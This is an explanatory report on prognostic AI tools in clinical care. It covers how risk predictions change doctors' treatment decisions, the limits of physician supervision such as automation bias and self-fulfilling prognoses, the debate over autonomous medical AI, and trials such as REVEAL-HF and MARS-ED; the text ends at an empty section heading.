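# Prognostic AI in treatment decisions: how far it affects patients when a doctor has the final say

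## How a prediction reaches a patient

A prognostic tool is software that estimates a patient's future outcome, such as the chance of dying within a year or deteriorating overnight. Doctors have had simpler versions, such as points charts and risk equations, for decades. Many newer tools use machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in the records of past patients, and some work from images or a live feed of vital signs. The treating doctor looks at the estimate and then decides whether to start a drug, operate, move the patient to intensive care or stop treatment. This report calls that arrangement supervision.

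Prognostic software can affect a patient's treatment by changing the decision of the supervising doctor, who does the prescribing. The software's influence is the difference between what happens when the doctor sees its prediction and what would have happened without it.

General practitioners in the United Kingdom use QRISK3, a conventional statistical model of a person's 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease, when deciding whether to offer statins, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment*. On hospital wards, eCART uses vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data to score an adult's risk of dying or moving to intensive care within 24 hours. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in June 2024, according to the clearance summary that Innolitics reproduces. ArteraAI Prostate analyses scanned biopsy slides to estimate a patient's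 10-year risks of distant metastasis and of death from prostate cancer. Urology Times reported its authorisation in August 2025. The FDA put both eCART and ArteraAI Prostate in Class II, the middle of three risk classes that determine how much scrutiny a device gets.

### Prognosis, diagnosis and the effect of treatment

A fictional woman of 78 is in hospital with heart failure, which means her heart pumps too little blood for her body's needs. A program on the ward computer estimates her risk of dying within a year at 30%. Programs of this kind exist. *Machine learning prediction of 1-year mortality in older patients with heart failure* (Yamada, Kagiyama and colleagues, 2026) describes one developed with data on patients aged 65 and over from 96 Japanese institutions.

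The 30% is a prognosis, not a diagnosis. TRIPOD, a reporting standard whose full title begins *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, distinguishes the two by time. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a disease is present at the moment of prediction, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that an event will happen within some later period. Some products don't fit clearly into either category. FDA cleared a sepsis flagging device from Bayesian Health in April 2026 and lists it, in its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, under software for the "prediction or diagnosis" of sepsis.

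Neither kind of estimate shows a doctor how much difference a treatment would make, which is what she most needs to know when choosing one. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that for this she would ideally have both the patient's risk with the treatment and the patient's risk without it. The difference between the two is the treatment effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the woman's risk is 30% without a certain drug and 24% with it, while the man in the next bed has a risk of 30% either way. They have the same prognosis without the drug, but only she has a reason to take it.

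Most prognostic models estimate neither a patient's risk with the treatment nor the risk without it. Their developers used records in which some patients had the treatment and some did not, so the models predict risk "under current care", meaning the risk if doctors go on treating such patients as they did in those records. One well-known pneumonia model put patients with asthma at low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. If so, a doctor who sent such patients home because of the low prediction would have taken away the care that had lowered their risk.

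Adding the treatment to the model as another input does not solve this. van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a 75-year-old woman who smokes into PREDICT, a New Zealand model of 5-year cardiovascular risk. Her predicted risk was 15% with blood pressure medication marked "yes" and 11% with it marked "no". People who take the medication are more likely to have a past diagnosis of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out. That probably explains the higher risk, so the result does not show that the medication does harm.

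A few products are designed to estimate both a patient's prognosis and whether a treatment is likely to help. The prostate cancer report from the company Artera lists a prognostic risk group and, for men with intermediate-risk cancer, a separate marker of whether short-term hormone therapy is likely to help.

### From output to outcome

Several things have to happen before the 30% estimate makes any difference to the woman. Her doctor has to see it, and it has to change the doctor's own estimate. A doctor who already put her risk at about 30% learns nothing new, but this one may have guessed 15%. The higher estimate then has to change a decision, for instance to add a drug and bring forward a clinic visit. The doctor can't add a drug if the woman is already on every one that suits her. The decision then has to lead to treatment, which it won't if her kidneys can't tolerate the drug or the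 prescription is never filled. Finally, the treatment has to change what happens to her. It won't if she would have lived through the year without it, as many patients would, or if she dies despite it.

A prediction can fail to influence care at any of these points, and in practice some fail at each. HeartLogic is an algorithm that reads sensors in implanted heart devices and warns of worsening heart failure. *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring* followed 100 of its alerts. The investigators judged 60 of them clinically meaningful. In 48 of the 60, the clinician had not known about the problem, and 43 of those 48 led to some clinical action. Fewer than half of the alerts therefore led to action on a problem that was new to the clinician, and such action does not always improve the patient's outcome.

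For a whole group of patients, the chain reduces to a product:

change in outcomes = patients shown the output × share of decisions changed × effect of the changed treatment

Doctors see a patient's risk score, and it affects the patient by changing the doctor's treatment decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors see scores for 1,000 patients and change their decision for 6% of them, so 60 patients get different treatment. If the new treatment lowers the one-year risk of death by 5 percentage points, the score prevents 60 × 0.05 = 3 deaths. If the new treatment raises the risk by 5 points, the score causes 3 deaths. If no decisions change, or the new treatment doesn't alter the risk, the number of deaths stays the same, however accurate the score is.

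The last term is an average, so opposite effects can cancel out. Suppose 40 of the 60 patients get more treatment and their risk of death falls by 3 percentage points, while the other 20 get less and their risk rises by 6. We would expect 1.2 fewer deaths in the first group and 1.2 more in the second. A trial that counted deaths would find no effect, although the score had changed the care of 60 people and harmed some of them.

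The share of decisions changed is easy to overstate, because a doctor may agree with the output but would have prescribed the same drug without it. When an output points to a particular action, the relevant figure is the follow rate, which is the share of cases in which the clinician does what the output suggests and would not have done so otherwise. Estimating it requires a comparison group of patients whose doctors did not see the output.

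### How good the number is

Four more invented patients show what accuracy means for a tool like this.

| Patient | Predicted risk of death within a year | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | died |
| B | 30% | alive |
| C | 20% | died |
| D | 10% | alive |

Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient who died and one who lived, in which the model ranks the patient who died higher. Here A and C died, and B and D lived. The model correctly ranks A above B and D, and C above D, but wrongly ranks C below B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

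Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Four patients are too few to check it. With a few hundred, researchers can count the deaths among patients whose predicted risk of death was about 30%. If the model is well calibrated, about 30 in every 100 of them will have died.

A model can estimate a group's overall risk fairly well but still be poor at identifying which patients will die. *Prognosis and Risk Stratification of Patients with Advanced Heart Failure* (2025) tested three established scores on outpatients, of whom 19% died within a year. The median predicted risks were 24.8%, 16% and 16.1%, fairly close to the group's actual death rate. But each score had an AUC of about 0.54, hardly better than chance at distinguishing the patients who would die from those who would live. Conversely, a model that gave a 90% risk of death to everyone who died and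 80% to everyone who lived would rank patients perfectly but badly mislead any doctor who took the percentages at face value.

A decision threshold is the level at which a prediction leads to action. With a threshold of 25%, the doctor of the four patients acts on A and B, so she misses C's death and treats B, who would have lived without treatment. At 15% she catches both deaths but still treats B. In larger groups, a lower threshold usually produces more false alarms. eCART, which had an AUC of 0.828 in its prospective validation, has default thresholds of 93 and 97 on its 100-point scale. In the figures that Innolitics reproduces, 48.8% of the scores that preceded a death or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours were 93 or above, but only 8.9% of scores that high were followed by such an event. Raising the threshold to 97 lowers the first figure to 33.7% and raises the second to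 14.2%, which still leaves about six false alarms for each true one.

The threshold can also depend on staffing. In the trial protocol *Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care*, palliative care specialists review the algorithm's 40 highest-scoring patients each week and judge whether a referral is appropriate.

None of these measures addresses the last term of the product. *From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outcome model predicts what will happen if doctors keep deciding as they did before, so its accuracy cannot show what would happen if they started using its predictions to make decisions.

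### Scores, recommendations and defaults

Hospitals can deliver the same prediction in different ways, and the way they choose bears mostly on the share of decisions that change.

The simplest way to present a prediction is to show the score alone. *Alerting Clinicians to 1-Year Mortality Risk in Patients Hospitalized With Heart Failure* (Ahmad, Desai and colleagues, 2022) describes the REVEAL-HF trial, in which the record system showed clinicians the patient's one-year risk of death and a risk category, with no advice on what to do about it. The trial covered 3,124 adults, and the model had an AUC of 0.74. Healio's *REVEAL-HF* (2022) reports that 38.9% of patients in the alert group died within a year or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 39.3% under usual care. Prescriptions at discharge did not differ either, so it seems the alerts did not change treatment. Ahmad's explanation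 was that clinicians "do not know what to do with this information".

An alert can also recommend an action. PROMPT-HF tested one for outpatients with heart failure. The alert contained no mortality score, so it was not a prognostic tool, but it illustrates the format. When the clinician opened the ordering screen, it listed the recommended drug classes the patient was missing and linked to an order form for them. The American College of Cardiology's *PROMPT-HF Trial* (2022) reports that 25.7% of patients in the alert group had a drug class added within 30 days, against 18.7% in the other group. Most of those additions would have happened anyway, but the alert led to an additional seven percentage points, or one patient in every 14. A similar alert for patients in hospital did not raise prescriptions at discharge, according to the American College of Cardiology's *EHR Alerts for Management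 of Acute HF in Hospitalized Patients* (2023).

A default goes further, because it takes effect unless the clinician overrides it. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, tested a default referral across 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. A rule-based points score, with no machine learning, identified patients with advanced cancer who might need palliative care, which treats symptoms and distress. The clinician got a message and had 48 hours to opt out and give a reason. Otherwise, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit. Clinicians let the referral stand for 265 of 296 patients, and 166 of them agreed to go. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the default group had completed a visit, compared with 8.3% in the comparison clinics. Survival did not differ between the two groups.

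That is a far larger change in care than either heart failure alert produced. We can't attribute the whole gap to the default, because the trials differ in too many other ways. For example, accepting a referral that a nurse will arrange is easier than adjusting heart drugs in a frail patient. Still, although the doctor has the final say in all of these designs, a default changes the patient's care unless she intervenes, whereas a bare score changes it only if she acts.

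Real products combine these forms. eCART shows a score with a colour category, and each hospital sets its own routine for what staff do when a patient's score crosses a threshold. Under eCART's indications for use, clinicians should not base any treatment decision on the score alone.

### More treatment or less

The doctor treating the woman with the 30% risk might add a drug and see her within a week. The doctor might also bring up palliative care, or ask whether the woman would want resuscitation if her heart stopped. Both responses are reasonable when a patient's prognosis is poor.

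Many tools are meant to prompt the first response. A high QRISK3 result is a reason to offer statins, and a high eCART score is a reason to examine the patient and monitor her more closely. The second response can lead to treatment limitation, a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, such as an order not to resuscitate or the withdrawal of life support. Palliative care falls between the two, since patients can have it alongside treatment of the disease. In the Tennessee trial, though, it was associated with less treatment near the end of life. Among patients who died, 6.5% of the default group had cancer drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 16.1% of the comparison group. These percentages represent only 6 and 14 people, so the estimate is rough.

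Doctors tend to give some of the sickest patients less treatment even without seeing a prediction. Healio reports that in REVEAL-HF, patients with higher predicted risk tended to be less likely to receive the standard heart failure drugs, and the pattern was the same whether or not the clinician had seen the score. Some of these patients probably could not tolerate the drugs.

The right response to a predicted risk depends on the treatment effect as well as the risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of ECMO, a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs outside the body. A high risk of death may mean that ECMO is futile for a patient with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but ECMO may save a patient with an equally high risk who has just had a transplant.

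The treatment decision also affects whether a mistaken prediction can be recognised afterwards. If an overestimated risk of death leads a doctor to prescribe an extra drug, the patient may suffer side effects, but she can still survive, which would count against the prediction. If it leads the doctor to withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct. Such a prediction is called self-fulfilling because acting on it helps bring about the predicted outcome.

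## Three views of what a supervising doctor achieves

A wrong prediction can hurt a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. The people who build, use and study prognostic tools disagree about how much a supervising doctor protects patients. Some think supervision contains the risk, because the doctor can ignore the prediction. Others think much of the risk remains, because seeing the prediction changes the judgement that is supposed to check it. A third group wants predictions to change decisions and considers a tool that doctors ignore a waste.

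### The doctor as a safeguard

The first argument for supervision is that the doctor has information the model lacks. The 78-year-old woman with the 30% risk may have told her doctor that she stopped taking her tablets last month because they made her dizzy, or that she would refuse another stay in hospital. Her record may not contain either fact in a form the model can use. A doctor can also spot a prediction that makes no medical sense. The pneumonia model's prediction of low risk for patients with asthma should look wrong to a doctor, even if she doesn't know how the model produced it.

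The American Medical Association (AMA) defends this position. Its August 2026 framework on the physician's role, quoted in Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), makes doctors responsible for weighing the evidence and the competing risks, and for fitting the decision to the patient's "unique circumstances, preferences, and goals", none of which are included in a predicted risk of 30%. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop". In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over recommendations made with AI. The survey is good evidence of what doctors want, but it doesn't measure how well they use that authority.

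The doctor is also legally responsible for the decision, which gives her a reason to take care. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) explains that European data protection law gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. Official guidance extends this right to decisions about access to health services. It also requires the human reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

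Developers often make the same argument when they describe their products. If the output is one of many items a doctor weighs, an error in it should matter about as much as an error in any other.

### A survival estimate from a photograph

By October 2026, Raymond Mak, a radiation oncologist at the Mass General Brigham Cancer Institute in Boston, and his colleagues had published FAHR-FaceSurvival, a model that predicts a cancer patient's survival from a single photograph of the face. They trained a general model on more than 40 million face images, then adapted it with photographs of more than 30,000 cancer patients and tested it on 3,820 patients. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Model Trained on 40 Million Faces Predicts Cancer Mortality Risk*, 64 of the 122 patients with the highest scores died within 90 days of the photograph, compared with about 2% of the 975 in the lowest-risk group.

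Mak argues that oncologists already judge patients by how they look, and do it badly. Doctors are "in general not very good at estimating end-of-life expectancy", he says in The Straits Times' *AI tool predicts cancer survival chances with single face photo, study finds*. An oncologist deciding whether a frail patient can tolerate chemotherapy relies partly on an impression formed as the patient walks in, and another oncologist might form a different one. The software would make that impression more consistent. Mak calls the software's score "one more piece of information" and thinks it unlikely that anyone will use it to deny patients treatment.

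Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey who had no part in the study, replied that the tool is not ready for clinical use. The researchers did not measure the doctors' assessments of each patient's general health and fitness, so they could not show that the score adds anything useful to them. Bober also pointed out in IBTimes UK's *Your Selfie Could Soon Sit in Your Medical Record* that the scores rank patients within a group, and that nobody has validated them as survival probabilities for individuals. An oncologist who assumed that a patient with a top score was dying would often be wrong, since 58 of the 122 highest-scoring patients were still alive after 90 days.

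Bober's objection about added information is the more serious one for Mak's description. The model relies mostly on the bridge of the nose and the area just under the eyes, and Mak found that Hippocrates had listed a sharp nose and sunken eyes among the signs of approaching death. Suchi Saria, who directs a machine learning and healthcare laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, raises the same doubt in PhillyVoice's *This AI model is trained to predict cancer survival* (2026). She asks whether the model has found a new biological marker or is measuring signs of illness that clinicians already recognise. If it is measuring familiar signs, a doctor who notices sunken eyes and then sees a high score may count the same sign twice and become more confident without having learned anything.

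There are also errors the doctor could not correct. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, warns that a model trained on faces also picks up race, and with it the effects of unequal access to care. A doctor looking at one score can't tell how much of it reflects those effects. The researchers accept that relying on the score alone could lead doctors to undertreat people who look old, and to give frail people who look young treatment they can't tolerate. IBTimes UK's *Could Your Face Reveal Your Cancer Survival Odds?* notes that nobody yet knows whether using the predictions would improve survival.

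### A check that the output has already changed

Critics of supervision object that the doctor usually makes up her mind after seeing the model's output, which can bias her judgement even if she has information the model lacks. One such bias is anchoring, in which a first number or opinion influences later judgement even when other evidence points elsewhere. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead her to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. Holm and colleagues describe automation bias as quite prevalent in medical decisions and say that no known measure reliably removes it. Heavy workloads and time pressure make it worse. Trust in the system does too, so a hospital that buys a good tool and tells its staff how good it is will tend to increase the bias.

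They illustrate this with an invented junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her department's guideline tells her to use an AI system for patients with chest pain, and she believes, correctly, that it is more accurate than the average cardiologist. For one patient, the system gives a 76% likelihood of condition A and recommends the treatment for A. The patient's history fits, so she gives the treatment. But the patient has condition E, for which that treatment is dangerous. She made the decision, and a court could find her negligent if a specialist would have got it right. Yet overruling the system might have felt like overruling a senior colleague on the telephone.

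A supervising doctor's legal duty doesn't clearly give her a reason to choose the right answer. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) summarises the argument of Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors in negligence claims. It says a doctor who rejects a sound output may face an allegation of negligence, while one who follows a bad output becomes the obvious target for a claim. Companies have a reason to leave doctors with this risk. Jae Won Joh, of The Permanente Medical Group, says he has assessed more than 100 healthcare AI companies and found only a handful willing to take any legal responsibility, while the rest told him that they had a human in the loop.

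*Clinician in the loop* (2026), written for the BMJ by the endocrinologist David Toro-Tobon and colleagues, concludes that patients cannot rely on a supervising doctor as a failsafe. Clinicians who are already short of time and attention would have to detect the errors of complex software while also caring for patients. The law professor Nicholson Price makes a similar point in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), and adds that clinicians are most rushed in poorly funded hospitals and clinics. If he is right, supervision is weakest where patients may have few other protections.

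Some invented numbers show how much the loss of independence matters. Suppose a program badly misjudges 10 patients in 100, and a doctor working alone would also misjudge 10 in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same patient in about 1 case in 100. Now suppose that when the program is wrong, the doctor adopts its estimate half the time and otherwise judges as well as she would alone. Of the 10 patients the program misjudges, she follows it on 5 and makes her own mistake on about 0.5 of the others. Her supervision still removes nearly half of the program's errors, but it leaves 5.5 in 100, while a hospital that assumed two independent checks would expect 1.

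A prognosis is usually harder to check than a diagnosis. Toro-Tobon describes an endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst on a thyroid scan where the software reports probable cancer. She can settle the matter with a biopsy, although the patient may not need one. The other doctor has no test to check whether the 78-year-old woman's risk is really 30%. Her outcome a year later won't settle it either, because a patient with a 30% risk may live or die. If the prediction is self-fulfilling, the outcome will seem to confirm it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues have shown formally how a model can stay accurate while the decisions it prompts harm patients.

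People who trust supervision can fairly answer part of this by proposing that doctors record their own estimate before opening the software's. That would keep the two judgements separate at the start, but it would not give doctors a way to find out which estimate was right.

### Influence as the purpose

For anyone who builds a prognostic tool to improve care, the tool has failed if doctors treat patients exactly as before. The alerts in REVEAL-HF apparently left treatment unchanged. That is reassuring if you fear wrong predictions, but on this view it is disappointing, because patients seem to have gained nothing from the model. The obvious remedy is to link the prediction to an action.

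The action may be a palliative care review, as in the trial protocol described earlier, or a bedside visit when an eCART score is high. The argument for the review is that a woman with only weeks to live cannot choose to spend them at home if her doctor hasn't realised how little time she has. The argument for the visit is that a deteriorating patient needs help before her heart stops. In both cases, the patient benefits only if somebody does something they would not otherwise have done.

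Mak holds part of this view too. He defends his face-photo tool on the ground that doctors "tend to overtreat" at the end of life. If the tool is to correct that, some patients will get less treatment because of their scores. That may well be good for them, but it means the score is more than one item of information among others, and its errors as well as its benefits will affect patients.

### The claim that doctors make good software worse

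In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay that took the case for influence much further. It was written by Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and former White House adviser; his colleague Abe Baker-Butler; the investor Vinod Khosla; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an online clinic built around AI. They argue that, for at least some kinds of work, AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors aided by AI, and that having a doctor correct the software's errors is likely to make its performance worse. In *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, an earlier essay he co-wrote, Vinod Khosla also rejected the rule that doctors must always have the final say.

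Their main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which compared people, AI and the two together. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) explains that combining the two improved results when people alone had outperformed the AI, but gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people. In a medical example from the essay, cited in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the language model GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, while physicians using the same model scored 76%.

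Emanuel explains how this can happen. If software is right 99.9% of the time, he told Southwick, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one. His point can be written as a condition. Let *w* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the doctor corrects, and *b* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides. Supervision reduces the number of errors only if

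*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *b*

A doctor who corrected 60% of wrong outputs and wrongly changed 5% of right ones would reduce errors only if the software were wrong often enough. With software that is wrong for 100 patients in 1,000, she would correct 60 errors and add 45. With software that is wrong for 10 in 1,000, she would correct 6 and add about 50. At Emanuel's figure of 99.9% accuracy, she would have to be more than 999 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one to prevent more errors than she caused.

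A sensible doctor would presumably override less as the software improved, which would lower *b*. The JAMA paper doubts that she would do so enough. It cites algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. The paper also expects doctors who lean on AI to lose skill, which would lower *c*. Algorithm aversion is nearly the opposite of automation bias, in which doctors accept too much, but the same doctor may defer to the software on one patient and dismiss it on the next. In both cases, the important thing is whether she can tell a good output from a bad one.

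The argument does not transfer easily to prognosis. The essay covers taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease, but not forecasting a patient's survival. The condition above also applies only to outputs that are plainly right or wrong, and a 30% risk is neither for any one patient. The prognostic models in use also fall far short of 99.9%. The model in REVEAL-HF would rank about one in four pairs of patients in the wrong order.

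### Replies to the JAMA essay

Most of the studies behind the essay used simulated cases, so the cardiologist Eric Topol said its claim "remains unproven". Whyte made a similar complaint. The authors concede the shortage of real-world studies, which Emanuel blames on a lack of rules for regulation, liability and payment. A reader commenting on an essay by the oncologist Vinay Prasad explained why simulation could favour the software. Somebody has already checked and assembled a written case, so it contains few false facts for a doctor to catch. In a clinic, where records contain old mistakes, the doctor may be the only one trying to establish what is true.

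Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI often beats doctors when it has a well-prepared set of facts, and that doctors sometimes get in the way. But he questioned whether AI could get those facts from patients, citing an Oxford study in which it diagnosed much less well when laypeople described the case. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that the laypeople were describing somebody else's symptoms, and that one had reported the worst headache of a patient's life as a "bad headache".

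Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite a study of 461 real visits, in which an AI system questioned patients online and then recommended treatment. Reviewers rated 77.1% of the system's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67.1% of the physicians', according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). Emanuel and Baker-Butler count this as evidence against supervision because the physicians had access to the system's recommendations. It is the best evidence they offer, because the patients were real. But the physicians may not have read the recommendations, and the ratings don't measure what happened to the patients.

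The internist Sumant Ranji develops that last objection in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He says doctors have learned from decades of work on hospital quality that a better process does not necessarily produce a better outcome. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where an AI assistant improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect the rate of treatment failure.

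Supervision also looks better when doctors with AI are compared with doctors without it. The JAMA essay compares doctors using AI with AI alone. But if a doctor will decide in any case, the relevant question is whether the patient does better with the output than without it. The essay cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors using AI did not beat AI alone. This appears to be the same review that Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* describes, in which clinicians using AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians without it. The two findings can both be true, and the second is closer to how hospitals use prognostic tools today.

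Wachter's remaining objection is that accuracy scores leave out some of what doctors do. He compares doctors to doormen, who kept their jobs after automatic doors arrived because they had always done more than open doors. One example he gives of such work, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, is telling a patient that the prognosis is grave. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors' errors kill people, while keeping doormen does not. Prasad grants that patients need a human being when they hear such news but doubts that it has to be an oncologist. He also gives little weight to complaints that two of the four authors have a financial interest in the business, because he says most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend.

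### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this dispute is about facts that researchers can investigate. The most basic is whether doctors change treatment when they see a prognosis. If they seldom do, wrong predictions will cause little harm, but only because doctors ignore the tool, which is not evidence that they are vigilant. Their patients would also gain little from correct predictions.

If doctors do act on predictions, the case for supervision depends on whether they catch the wrong ones. Comparing doctors' average accuracy with and without the tool doesn't show this, because a doctor who follows every prediction will appear accurate whenever the software is mostly right. Researchers have to show doctors predictions already known to be wrong and see what the doctors do, as Vinas and colleagues have done.

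A prediction that changes a doctor's decision may leave the patient better or worse off, however accurate it is. The doctor may choose a treatment that doesn't work because of an accurate prediction, or have a conversation that the patient badly needed because of a rough one. People who want predictions to have more influence assume that the changed decisions are better on average, and only a comparison of patients' outcomes can show that.

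Supporters of supervision tend to assume that if a tool made decisions worse, doctors would notice the harm and stop using it. That assumption is hardest to defend when the tool's predictions are self-fulfilling.

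## Whether doctors change treatment when shown a prognosis

The most direct way to measure the influence of a prognosis is to show it to doctors for some patients and not for others, without advising them what to do. Few researchers have run such trials, and most of those who did found no difference in care between the two groups. An exception is a 1993 study of severe head injury, in which doctors gave less intensive care to patients with the worst predictions. The trials that found no difference give some support to the view that the doctor is a safeguard, but how much depends on what each one measured and what it could have missed.

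### SUPPORT

Researchers gave doctors calculated prognoses long before hospitals had machine learning. SUPPORT (the Study to Understand Prognoses and Preferences for Outcomes and Risks of Treatments), published in JAMA in 1995, found that doctors often failed to discuss with seriously ill hospital patients which treatments they wanted, according to *Efficacy of a Communication-Priming Intervention on Documented Goals-of-Care Discussions in Hospitalized Patients*. To change this, the investigators gave doctors prognostic information about their patients. They also had nurses help with advance care planning, in which patients say what treatment they would want if they became sicker, according to *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*.

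The systematic review *Improving hospital-based end of life care processes and outcomes* reports no significant improvement in patients' pain, their use of hospital resources, or agreement between doctors and patients about withholding resuscitation. The median time before a doctor wrote a do-not-resuscitate order did not improve either.

SUPPORT found no effect even though nurses were involved as well, so prognoses alone would presumably have had no more effect. But a median can hide changes for a minority of patients. If doctors had written the do-not-resuscitate order much earlier for one patient in 20 and at the usual time for everyone else, the median would hardly have moved.

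### REVEAL-HF

The heart failure trial REVEAL-HF came closer to isolating the effect of a prognosis, because its alert showed clinicians only the patient's one-year risk of death. It ran from November 2019 to March 2021 in the Yale New Haven Health System, which includes small community hospitals and large referral centres. Patients were eligible if a blood test pointed to heart failure and they had received intravenous diuretics, which remove excess fluid, within 24 hours of admission. Ahmad and colleagues report that a computer randomly assigned 1,590 patients to the alert group and 1,534 to usual care.

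The alert appeared when the clinician was entering orders. According to The Hospitalist, it showed a percentage beside a colour-coded bar divided into five risk categories, from very low to very high. AJMC's *Heart Failure Prognosis Not Improved by Risk Score Prediction* (2022) gives a median of nine alerts per patient and five per clinician.

The combined outcome of readmission or death was about equally common in the two groups, occurring in 619 patients in the alert group and 603 in the usual-care group. 2 Minute Medicine reports that 27.1% of the alert group died within a year, compared with 26.1% of the usual-care group. Readmissions did not differ significantly either, and the median hospital stay was 4.4 days with the alert and 4.3 without it.

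Besides prescriptions at discharge, the investigators compared the use of implanted defibrillators (which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms), mechanical heart pumps, heart transplants and referrals to palliative care. None of these differed significantly between the groups.

Palliative referrals are the most interesting of these because a high risk of death is a clear reason to refer a patient. In the conference results that The Hospitalist reported in 2021, doctors referred 15.6% of high-risk patients in the alert group and 23.4% of those under usual care. For very-high-risk patients, the figures were 40% and 50%. Referrals may have been less common with alerts, the opposite of what was intended, but so few patients had scores this high that chance could easily explain both differences.

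Clinicians could also say what they thought of the estimate. According to 2 Minute Medicine, 63.6% were "not sure" about it, 29.3% thought it seemed appropriate, 5.3% thought it was too low, and 1.7% thought it was too high.

Their doubts may have been reasonable. AJMC reports that the model put 25.1% of patients below a 5% risk of death, 48.7% between 5% and 15%, and 20% between 15% and 30%. Even if all these patients had been at the top of their category and the remaining 6% had a predicted risk of 100%, the average predicted risk would have been only about 21%, yet more than a quarter of the patients died. If the published figures all describe the same patients, the model underestimated their risk, which its AUC would not show.

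Most alerts were reassuring, because nearly three in four patients had a "low" or "very low" score. The 78-year-old woman's 30% would have been higher than the scores of about 94% of the trial's patients. A doctor who reads that a patient is at low risk has no new reason to add a drug or call the palliative care team. REVEAL-HF provides a good deal of evidence about how doctors respond to a mildly reassuring number of doubtful calibration, but much less about how they respond to an alarming one.

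The trial could have missed some changes in care, such as a bedside talk about prognosis, which would not count as a referral. The same clinicians could also have treated patients in both groups. They might have applied what they learned from the alerts to patients without alerts, which would have reduced the difference between the groups. But with a median of five alerts per clinician, they had little opportunity to learn.

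### MARS-ED

A more recent trial, MARS-ED, had a better model and an even smaller effect. It took place in the emergency department of Maastricht University Medical Center+ in the Netherlands. The score it tested, RISKINDEX, uses machine learning to predict death within 31 days from a patient's age, sex and routine laboratory tests. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that 1,303 adults took part. Doctors saw the score for 644 of them but not for the other 659.

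*Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure in which doctors in the score group saw the RISKINDEX result only after they had fully assessed the patient and formed a preliminary plan. A researcher first asked the doctor how ill the patient seemed, how worrying the case was, and whether the patient's death within 31 days would be a surprise. In the score group, the researcher then showed the doctor the result next to the average risk for people of the same age and sex, and asked whether the doctor wanted to change the plan. The possible changes ranged from ordering another test to moving the patient to intensive care, and included adding or removing limits on treatment.

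Doctors changed the plan for 1 of the 644 patients. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each. A subgroup of doctors rated the score's added value as low.

A bad model can't explain this, because RISKINDEX ranked patients better than the doctors did. Its AUC was 0.84, a little below the 0.88 to 0.98 it had achieved in earlier tests at other hospitals, while the doctors' answers to the three questions had AUCs between 0.73 and 0.76. This suggests that many of the doctors could have learned something from the model.

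The timing of the score probably matters more. A doctor who has told a researcher her opinion and settled on a plan has a reason to stand by both. The procedure resembles the earlier proposal that doctors record their own estimate before opening the software's, and its drawback is that the score becomes a late second opinion. MARS-ED is therefore good evidence about scores that arrive after the plan, but weaker evidence about wards where the score is already on the screen when the doctor opens the record.

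Doctors in the comparison group answered the same questions about the risk of death, which may have made them think about that risk more than they would in ordinary care. If so, the comparison group could also have had some of the benefit of a prognosis.

### More accurate forecasts and the same decisions

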